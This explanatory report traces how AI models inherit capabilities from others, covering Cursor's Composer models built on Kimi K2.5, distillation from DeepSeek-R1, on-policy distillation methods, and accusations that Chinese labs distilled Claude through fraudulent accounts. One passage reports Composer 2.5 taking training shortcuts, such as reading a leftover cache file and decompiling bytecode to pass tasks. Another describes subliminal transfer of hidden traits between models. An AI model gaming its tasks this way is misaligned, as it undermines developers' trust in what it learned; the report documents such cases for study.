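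Training continued after the release. According to Cursor's *Composer*, the company also uses customers' interactions with the model as a reward and can release an improved checkpoint several times a day. An inspector's copy could therefore be out of date the same day.

### Base and successor compared

Cursor ran both models in its own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' real sessions. Its typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and its requests are much shorter and vaguer. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists of real software problems in several programming languages.

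| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Measured against Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K2.5, Composer 2's gain on Terminal-Bench shrinks from 14.4 points to 10.9, and its gain on SWE-bench Multilingual shrinks from 8.6 to 0.7. The difference is probably due to Cursor's harness, which Composer 2 had trained in for its whole RL run and Kimi K2.5 had not. Chan and colleagues themselves call the two models' results on SWE-bench Multilingual similar.

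That leaves CursorBench as the main evidence of a large improvement. The 25-point gain took the model past Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at 58.2, and close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 63.9. But Cursor wrote the test, keeps it private, and trained Composer 2 on tasks designed to resemble the same kind of work. Private tests can also leak into training data. Cursor left CursorBench out of the results in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about a later model, because an old copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally been included in the training data. Composer 2 is almost certainly much better than Kimi K2.5 at the work Cursor's customers do, but it is less clear from these numbers how much better it is at programming in general.

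Composer 2.5 strengthens the case. It came out on 18 May 2026, according to handyai (2026) in *Model Drop*, about two months after Composer 2.

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench v3.1 (harder tasks) | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 |

The CursorBench figures come from a harder version of the test, so they can't be compared with the 61.3 above. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scores 6.8 points higher than even Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, placed Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents.

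### What was new in Composer 2.5

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) describes Composer 2.5's recipe as the one Cursor used for Composer 2, starting again from Kimi K2.5's open weights. If so, Composer 2.5 was trained from the same base weights as Composer 2, not from Composer 2's own weights.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains two changes to the RL. The first addresses a weakness of giving a whole rollout a single reward. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the task, the mistake hardly affects its reward. Cursor goes back to that point and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. This is a form of on-policy distillation, in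 which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Here the teacher is the same model with the hint, so Cursor doesn't need a stronger one.

The second change was to train on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The model had begun to solve most of its training problems, which left it little to learn from them. In one new type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rewrite it so that the program's tests pass. Composer 2.5 sometimes took shortcuts. In one case it found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. These shortcuts, which Cursor caught with monitoring tools, used skills that nobody had set out to train.

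### The compute split

On 20 March 2026, Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote on X that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final Composer 2 model came from its Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's training, according to Digital Applied (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. A chart splits the other 15% between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, at 7.5% each, according to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*.

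All of these numbers come from Cursor, and none has a unit attached. The equal shares for the two Kimi models do fit their roughly equal pretraining runs, which together took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Cursor was also counting FLOP, the totals would be:

- Composer 2: 5.8 × 10²⁴ / 0.25 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵, of which Cursor's part is 1.7 × 10²⁵
- Composer 2.5: 5.8 × 10²⁴ / 0.15 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵, of which Cursor's part is 3.3 × 10²⁵

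For Composer 2, that would equal pretraining Kimi on another 90 trillion tokens. If Cursor measured compute in GPU-hours, it could have reached the same fraction with far fewer FLOP, because RL tends to take a larger share of GPU-hours than of FLOP, as it did for R1-Zero. The fraction also depends on whether Cursor included the compute for generating rollouts. Robinson's reference to the final model suggests he left out trial runs.

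Even with a generous allowance for all this, Cursor did a substantial amount of training on top of Moonshot's model. The ratio is also relevant to whether Composer legally counts as a new model. But Cursor's share of the compute doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from Cursor's training. RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and Cursor got one from Moonshot without having to pretrain on 30 trillion tokens itself.

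### Weight updates of a few gigabytes

During RL, one group of computers runs the model to produce rollouts and another adjusts the weights. The first group needs the new weights after every training step. At two bytes per weight, Composer 2 takes up about 2.1 terabytes, and sending all of that each time would be slow.

Cursor sends only the differences between the new weights and the previous ones. Training can change any weight, yet the differences compress to "a handful of gigabytes", which Chan and colleagues attribute to the small size of RL updates. Rounding probably explains much of this. In a common 16-bit format, the storable values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step moves each weight near 0.02 by 0.000001 (an assumed but realistic amount), only about one in 120 of their stored values changes. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so the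 small movements still add up over many steps. A list of which weights changed, and in which direction, would compress to around 10 gigabytes, which is close to what Cursor reports.

Composer 2's training used GPUs in three regions. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, ran the rollouts on clusters in the US and Europe. Each cluster downloaded the changes to the weights from ordinary cloud storage and rebuilt its own copy, with no direct connection to the training cluster.

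An agreement might rely on someone noticing when a whole model moves. A two-terabyte file is fairly conspicuous, but a recipient who already has the previous version can update it with five gigabytes. That is about the size of a film and takes 40 seconds to send at one gigabit per second.

This has limits. The recipient must get a full copy at some point, although anyone can download one if the model is open-weight. The differences also add up to a terabyte after 200 updates of 5 gigabytes each, which someone tracking total traffic might notice. And continued pretraining presumably changes the weights much more than RL does, so the step from Kimi K2.5 to the start of Composer 2's RL would not have compressed as well and would be harder to hide than the later steps.

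### How the base became known

Cursor did not name Kimi when it launched Composer 2. Outside developers found out from a reference to Kimi in a model identifier, the label that specifies which model a server should run. Robinson made his statement about the quarter of the compute as part of Cursor's response, and he promised to be clear about the base model at the next release.

Moonshot responded the same day, congratulating Cursor and saying it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. It added that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. The partnership mattered because Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Cursor had reportedly passed $1 billion in annual revenue in November 2025,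 or over $80 million a month, but the partnership may have had its own terms. In May, Digital Applied still considered it unconfirmed whether the name appeared in the editor.

Cursor has been open about the base since then. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush names Kimi K2.5 in the first paragraph and thanks its developers. The announcement of Composer 2.5 also names Kimi K2.5.

The discovery depended on a label that Cursor could easily have changed. Composer is available only through Cursor's own products, so outsiders had no weights to compare with Kimi's, and the published scores would not have revealed the connection. Without the label, establishing the model's ancestry would have required access to the weights, telltale patterns in its answers, or Cursor's cooperation.

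### What Cursor has released since

When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it said it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, gave more detail at a conference in June. According to attendees, the new model had more than 1.5 trillion parameters and no longer started from Kimi (Huxiu, *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购*, 2026).

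The two companies released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is probably the model that Truell described, although Cursor said only that they trained it jointly and did not name a base. Cursor (2026) announced the release of Grok 4.6 in August, in the week that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes another model with a new, larger base. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor became Grok Build at the end of November.

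As of early December 2026, however, Cursor still sells Composer 2.5 as its newest Composer model and lists Kimi K2.5 as its base. In July the company promised more models of that size but did not say what they would start from.

Kimi may also have influenced Grok 4.5, even if Grok 4.5 inherited none of its weights. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of developers working with AI agents, and Composer may well have written some of that text. Groups of agents also built many of the practice environments for Grok 4.5's RL. Cursor says this was one way it used the previous model to speed up work on the next, and in the same announcement it calls Composer 2.5 its previous model. A limit on Kimi K2.5 and everything that inherits its weights would cover both Composers but probably not Grok 4.5. If the limit also covered models that learned from a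 descendant's outputs, or from tasks a descendant helped build, it could apply to the main product of a US company that trained its own base model.

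## DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher for smaller models

DeepSeek released six smaller reasoning models alongside R1 in January 2025. It made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models, which Alibaba and Meta had pretrained, on about 800,000 example answers. None of their starting weights came from DeepSeek, so they learned from R1 only through text.

DeepSeek had already used the same examples, most of them written by R1's precursor Dev2, to turn V3-Base into Dev3. The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* therefore compare seven starting models after training on one set of examples:

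| Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (Dev3) | 78.1 | 71.2 |

Larger students mostly did better, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama at competition maths. Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o (9.3) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0) on AIME, a maths competition, but it was far behind both at science, where GPT-4o scored 49.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.0.

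Some of the distilled models' maths ability did not carry over to a newer exam. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for AIME 2025, which was held after the models' release. R1 and Alibaba's own reasoning model QwQ-32B each scored about 10 points lower than on the 2024 exam, while the distilled 32B model dropped 23 points, to 49.6, and the distilled 70B model dropped 14. Each exam has only 30 questions, so some of the difference may be chance. The distilled 32B model also scored 31.3 on a test of following instructions in several languages, compared with 68.3 for QwQ-32B.

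### Distillation and RL from the same starting point

DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B by RL alone, as it had trained R1-Zero, for more than 10,000 steps.

| Test | RL alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

RL had worked even less well on smaller models. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models started to repeat themselves. A separate RL run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, but this was still far below the distilled 7B model's 55.5%.

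The 47.0 came from one RL recipe, and a better one might have produced a higher score. Still, an inspector who used this recipe to test the potential of Qwen2.5-32B would have underestimated it by 25 points. Reaching the higher score took a good teacher, and examining the checkpoint could not have shown whether one would become available. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to improve a small model, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more RL.

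### s1 and its thousand examples

A student model can improve a lot with far fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, this would have cost $14, not counting the cost of collecting the examples.

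The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0. Intervening while it was running raised the score to 56.7. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software replaced the stop marker with "Wait", and the model continued and sometimes corrected itself.

The choice of examples strongly affected the score. The team started with 59,029 questions, removed badly formatted ones, and then removed every question that either of two Qwen models, including the one it was about to train, could already solve. It sampled the rest across 50 subject areas, favoring long reasoning. Training on a thousand well-formatted questions picked at random gave a score of only 36.7. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3, which on a 30-question exam is one question more than the selected set's 50.0.

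The result also depended on the base model. Muennighoff and colleagues think Qwen's pretraining data already contained a great deal of reasoning, so the thousand examples only activated an existing ability. They did not test this, for instance by repeating the experiment on a base model with little maths in its pretraining data. But it would explain why the training worked even though, by their own grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 example solutions were correct. Seven GPU-hours of training on such data could hardly have taught a model competition maths from nothing.

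The team later replaced the Gemini examples with ones from DeepSeek-R1, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes several sizes of the resulting s1.1 models. Changing teachers this way requires little more than new answers to the same questions.

### Do students copy only style?

An older objection to distillation, which was fair in 2023, is that a student model learns to sound like its teacher without becoming as capable. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked their fluent, confident and well-organised answers, but these were less factual than ChatGPT's, and broad imitation did not improve the models' scores on a test of factual questions. More imitation data made their style more similar to ChatGPT's. The students also learned ChatGPT's restraint, producing less toxic text than the models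 they started from.

The results from 2025 are hard to explain as style in this sense, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a confident tone doesn't improve the score. The change is probably partly due to the newer examples including the reasoning as well as the finished answer. While a polished answer to a factual question gives a student little of the knowledge behind it, a worked solution shows when to check a step or try another approach, and these habits help with problems that are not in the examples. The s1 model may well have copied mainly a way of working, but that was enough to nearly double its score.

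The 2023 finding still seems to hold for factual knowledge. A student model whose training data didn't cover a subject won't learn much about it from a few thousand answers on other topics. The distilled 32B model's large drop on AIME 2025 is a reason not to judge a student by one familiar test.

### Three training signals

R1's students and s1 learned by imitating complete answers. A developer with more access to the teacher can use richer signals. Let p(v) be the probability that the student gives to token v as the next token, and q(v) the teacher's probability for the same token. All three methods reduce a loss, added up over every position in a text:

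- Imitation of sampled answers: the teacher writes the text, and the loss at each position is −log p(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote. The student becomes more likely to write the same thing.
- Matching the teacher's probabilities: the text is again the teacher's, but the loss is Σ q(v) × log(q(v) / p(v)), summed over the vocabulary. This is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is large when the student neglects something the teacher would write.
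- On-policy distillation: the student writes the text, and the loss is Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)), the reverse KL divergence. It is large when the student favours something the teacher would not write.

Imitation requires only the teacher's text, which anyone who can use the model can collect, though some providers forbid this in their terms. With enough samples, it gives the same result as matching probabilities, because tokens appear in the teacher's text in proportion to the probabilities the teacher assigns them. The other two methods need those probabilities and, in their usual form, the same vocabulary in both models. DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary has 129,280 tokens and Qwen3's has 151,646, so their probabilities don't match up one to one. Developers therefore mostly use these methods within one family of models.

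A student trained by imitation learns only from text the teacher wrote, so its training doesn't cover the situations its own mistakes create. This is a weakness on long answers, where an early error can leave the student continuing from text unlike its training data, which makes further errors more likely. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by training the student on text it generates itself, including its mistakes.

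### One score per token

In RL the student also writes its own text, but the reward arrives only at the end. Suppose the question is 17 − 5 × 2, and the student subtracts first and gets 24 instead of 7. The probabilities below are invented, and each step counts as one token:

| Student's step | Student's p | Teacher's q | Token score, log(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 − 5 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
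| = 12 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| 12 × 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| = 24 | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |

In RL, every step gets equal blame for the wrong answer. If 4 of 16 attempts were correct, GRPO would give all four steps of this attempt an advantage of −0.58, including the two correct calculations. The token scores assign nearly all the blame to the decision to subtract first and none to the final "24", since it follows correctly from the earlier steps.

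A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per answer, however long the answer is, while token scores provide one number per token. Token scores are also informative when every attempt fails, whereas a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from those attempts.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) gives a real example in which a small Qwen model calculated how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan without accounting for melting. The larger teacher model penalised the phrases that led the student to treat the problem as pure arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer.

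### What on-policy distillation costs

Alibaba compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned by imitation. The GPU-hours are for the added stage only.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Imitation, then RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

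The *Qwen3 Technical Report* found that on-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning (RL) with a tenth of the computer time. Distillation also increased pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct, while RL did not. Alibaba trained all its smaller Qwen3 models first by imitation and then by on-policy distillation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for Alibaba's small models that also handle images.

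The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher, which had gone through RL itself. Learning a skill from a model that already has it generally takes much less compute than discovering it through RL, and Thinking Machines Lab measured the difference. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with RL, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base. RL took 70 steps to reach its final level, and the copy reached it in under 10. Distillation also used shorter texts and smaller batches, so overall it needed 50 to 100 times less compute. In another run, the student trained on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem and came close to the teacher's AIME score.

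The advantage was smaller in a more ordinary setting. To raise a student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024, on-policy distillation needed about 9 times less compute than further imitation training would have, or 30 times less if the developer also had to generate the imitation examples. Both figures are extrapolated, because nobody ran the larger imitation training.

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of internal documents and chat, the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher then brought instruction-following back up to 83% and raised the document score to 41%. An old checkpoint can therefore still be useful for training after its owner has replaced it.

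A developer that spends heavily on RL for one model can therefore transfer the resulting capabilities to other models at a small fraction of the cost. Counting only the compute used for distillation would miss most of the compute that went into those models.

### Ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek adopted the method for its largest models in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. As with V3.2, the company first trained specialists from a base model with fine-tuning and RL, including separate ones for short, long and very long reasoning.

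DeepSeek then replaced V3.2's final round of RL on mixed tasks with on-policy distillation, in which the specialists score the student's answers. The loss is a weighted sum over the N specialists:

L = w₁ × D(student, specialist 1) + … + w_N × D(student, specialist N)

D is the reverse KL divergence, and the weights w reflect each specialist's importance. The student should follow the maths specialist on maths problems and the coding specialist on code. A single student learned from more than ten teachers. DeepSeek says this method avoids the performance loss that often comes from averaging the specialists' model weights or running RL on all the tasks together.

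DeepSeek also computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of scoring only the token the student sampled, because it found that the noise from single tokens often made training unstable. In the arithmetic example, suppose the student's only alternative at the first step is to multiply first, and the student gives that option a probability of 0.40 while the teacher gives it 0.97. A single sampled token then scores −3.00 in 60% of attempts and +0.89 in the other 40%. The average is −1.44, but any one attempt is far from it. Summing over both options gives a divergence of 1.44 every time, which is the average with its sign reversed.

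The full sum takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less. It computes the terms for the student's 16 most likely tokens exactly and uses the sampled token to estimate the rest. The paper's teacher model averaged 47.7 on seven maths tests. A 4-billion-parameter student rose from 21.8 to 40.7 with single-token scores and to 45.1 with the new method. A 1.7-billion-parameter student rose only from 17.7 to 28.9 with the new method, so the student's size still limited how much it could learn.

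V4's lineage has many branches that come back together in one model, and an inspector with the final model sees only their combined effect.

### When on-policy distillation fails

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of teacher for each of two R1-distilled Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. One was a model of the same size that had gone through further RL. The other was the next larger distilled model, with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The students barely improved under the larger teachers, even though these had higher benchmark scores, but gained substantially from the RL-trained teachers of their own size.

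The teachers were correcting different things. The strongest corrections from the RL-trained teachers tended to fall at the start of sentences, where a model decides what to do next. Those from the larger teachers were more often in the middle of technical passages, at digits or recalled facts. Hong and colleagues break the size of the resulting change in the weights into three factors:

(size of update)² = disagreement × accessibility × coherence

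Disagreement measures how much the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's. Accessibility is how strongly the student's weights respond to the corrections. Coherence is how much corrections at different places push the weights in the same direction. It is 1 when two equal corrections push the same way and 0 when they push in opposite directions and cancel out. A student that disagrees strongly with its teacher can still learn almost nothing if accessibility or coherence is low.

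Weak student models can also get worse when they copy the teacher's local habits, such as writing "wait" more often, but can't carry the reasoning through. Their next answers are less coherent, and the teacher then has to score text that no correction could fix.

The remedy is to train the student to imitate the teacher's complete answers first. In tests on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, on-policy distillation after enough of this training improved AIME scores well beyond imitation alone, even when the imitation stage had not raised the student's accuracy much. Two checkpoints with similar scores can therefore differ greatly in how much they would gain from on-policy distillation.

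### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that are not visible in its training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which they told a teacher model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

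The trait passed to the student mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from weights w, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any text, the teacher's outputs differ from the base's by about J × d, where the table J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by η × Jᵀ × J × d, where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement and d is η × |J × d|², which is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. A student from another base has different weights and a different J, so the argument does not apply. The argument also fits the cat experiment only loosely, because the teacher's trait there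 came from an instruction, not from training.

Researchers have found the effect in several OpenAI models and in small Qwen and Gemma models, but they disagree about how general it is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA adapters. If that is right, full fine-tuning of the kind DeepSeek used may carry much less risk. The paper's experiments use open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student's preference for related traits can also rise, so testing only for the teacher's exact trait might miss part of what the student acquired.

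Developers often distil between models that share a base. DeepSeek-V4's specialists shared one, and the student that learned from them presumably started from it too. If one specialist had developed an unwanted behaviour during RL, the final model might still acquire it even if every visible sign of it were removed from the training text. An inspector would therefore have to test the specialists too, but a developer has little reason to keep them once the final model is finished.

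## The dispute over training on Claude's answers

DeepSeek trained small models on answers from its own model, R1, but a company can also train on answers from a competitor's model. In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of violating its terms of service by doing this with Claude. Anthropic did not allege that anyone had copied Claude's weights, but if the accusation is right, the weights of the Chinese models now contain some of Claude's skills because their developers trained them on text that Claude wrote.

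### The disclosures of February 2026

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, answering politically sensitive questions in ways that pass censorship |
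| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Working as an agent with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic says companies that collect Claude's answers for training want either good answers to train on or large numbers of practice tasks for RL. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed. Anthropic then released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

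Anthropic traced each campaign to a company "with high confidence", mainly from technical data attached to the requests. It published an approximate example of a prompt but not the requests themselves, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also has a commercial interest in the matter, and in the same statement it defended limits on chip exports to China and claimed that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The counts of exchanges don't establish that, since they measure how much text the companies collected, not how much their models improved.

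Anthropic's main safety concern was that a student model would acquire dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards. The concern is reasonable here because millions of exchanges about code and tools probably contain few refusals to learn from. Students trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 experiments did pick up some of its restraint along with its style, but their training data covered a broad mix of requests.

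OpenAI and Google had published their own complaints on 12 February. OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, according to a footnote in Mahmood's testimony to the committee. The Next Web reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Google's complaint, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to obtain Gemini's full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world and named no Chinese laboratory.

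### The US government's response

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. Asia Times quotes his concession that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He promised to share intelligence with US developers and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, but announced no sanctions. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

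A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

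The strongest official claim came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. They wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy for developing AI at Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) and the three companies that Anthropic had accused, CyberScoop reported.

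According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accuse DeepSeek of running campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models from mid-2025. They say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had also collected billions of tokens of text written by Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. The agencies say all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed it.

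The agencies also object that DeepSeek's supposed training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. That figure covers only the computer time for V3, so it would leave out some of DeepSeek's costs even if DeepSeek had never used a US model.

One recommendation is for developers to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. A student model trained on these answers might learn less or learn mistakes. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

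### China's reply and the question of permission

The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that the agencies provided no evidence. In July the ministry had said that many US companies trained on the outputs of Chinese models.

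The ministry is right that US developers do this. Much of the reasoning data for Olmo 3 came from DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique.

The difference is that Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from Kimi, because Moonshot publishes the model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The ministry's reply therefore defends the technique without answering the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials went a little further in private, telling US officials at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where the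 conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

The accusations also have implications for American products. If Moonshot used some of Claude's answers to train Kimi K2.5, Cursor's Composer 2 started from weights partly shaped by those answers, and Inkling learned from a model trained on them. A limit on Claude's weights would cover none of these models, but a limit on every model that learned from Claude's outputs, directly or through another model, might cover all three, including the two made by US companies with no access to the original exchanges.

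### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for its investigation, published in November 2026. It found that distillation from US models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. o1 had to answer each question only once, and the team could then reuse the examples to train any other model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

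Alibaba's researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model on the plans.

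Government documents encourage distillation to spread AI through manufacturing, but don't instruct companies to distil American models. The review is good evidence that the practice is common and that many researchers see no need to hide it. But its examples involve narrow skills and mostly smaller models, so they are little help in judging how much distilling Claude or GPT contributed to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's best models.

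### How much text the companies collected

Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them from MiniMax's exchanges. The table applies the same assumption to each company and adds two known datasets for comparison.

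| Data | Tokens, billions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 1.5–3.8 |
| The 800,000 examples used to train R1's students | About 4 |
| Fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 | About 20 |
| Moonshot's exchanges with Claude | 34–85 |
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 130–325 |

Lambert thought that amounts like MiniMax's could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect on its next large model. DeepSeek's total is not far below the 4 billion tokens that gave six small models much of R1's skill at maths. It would probably help DeepSeek's large models less because they already reasoned well after their own RL, while the small models had much more to learn. DeepSeek also divided its exchanges among several purposes, and an answer that only grades another answer contains little to imitate.

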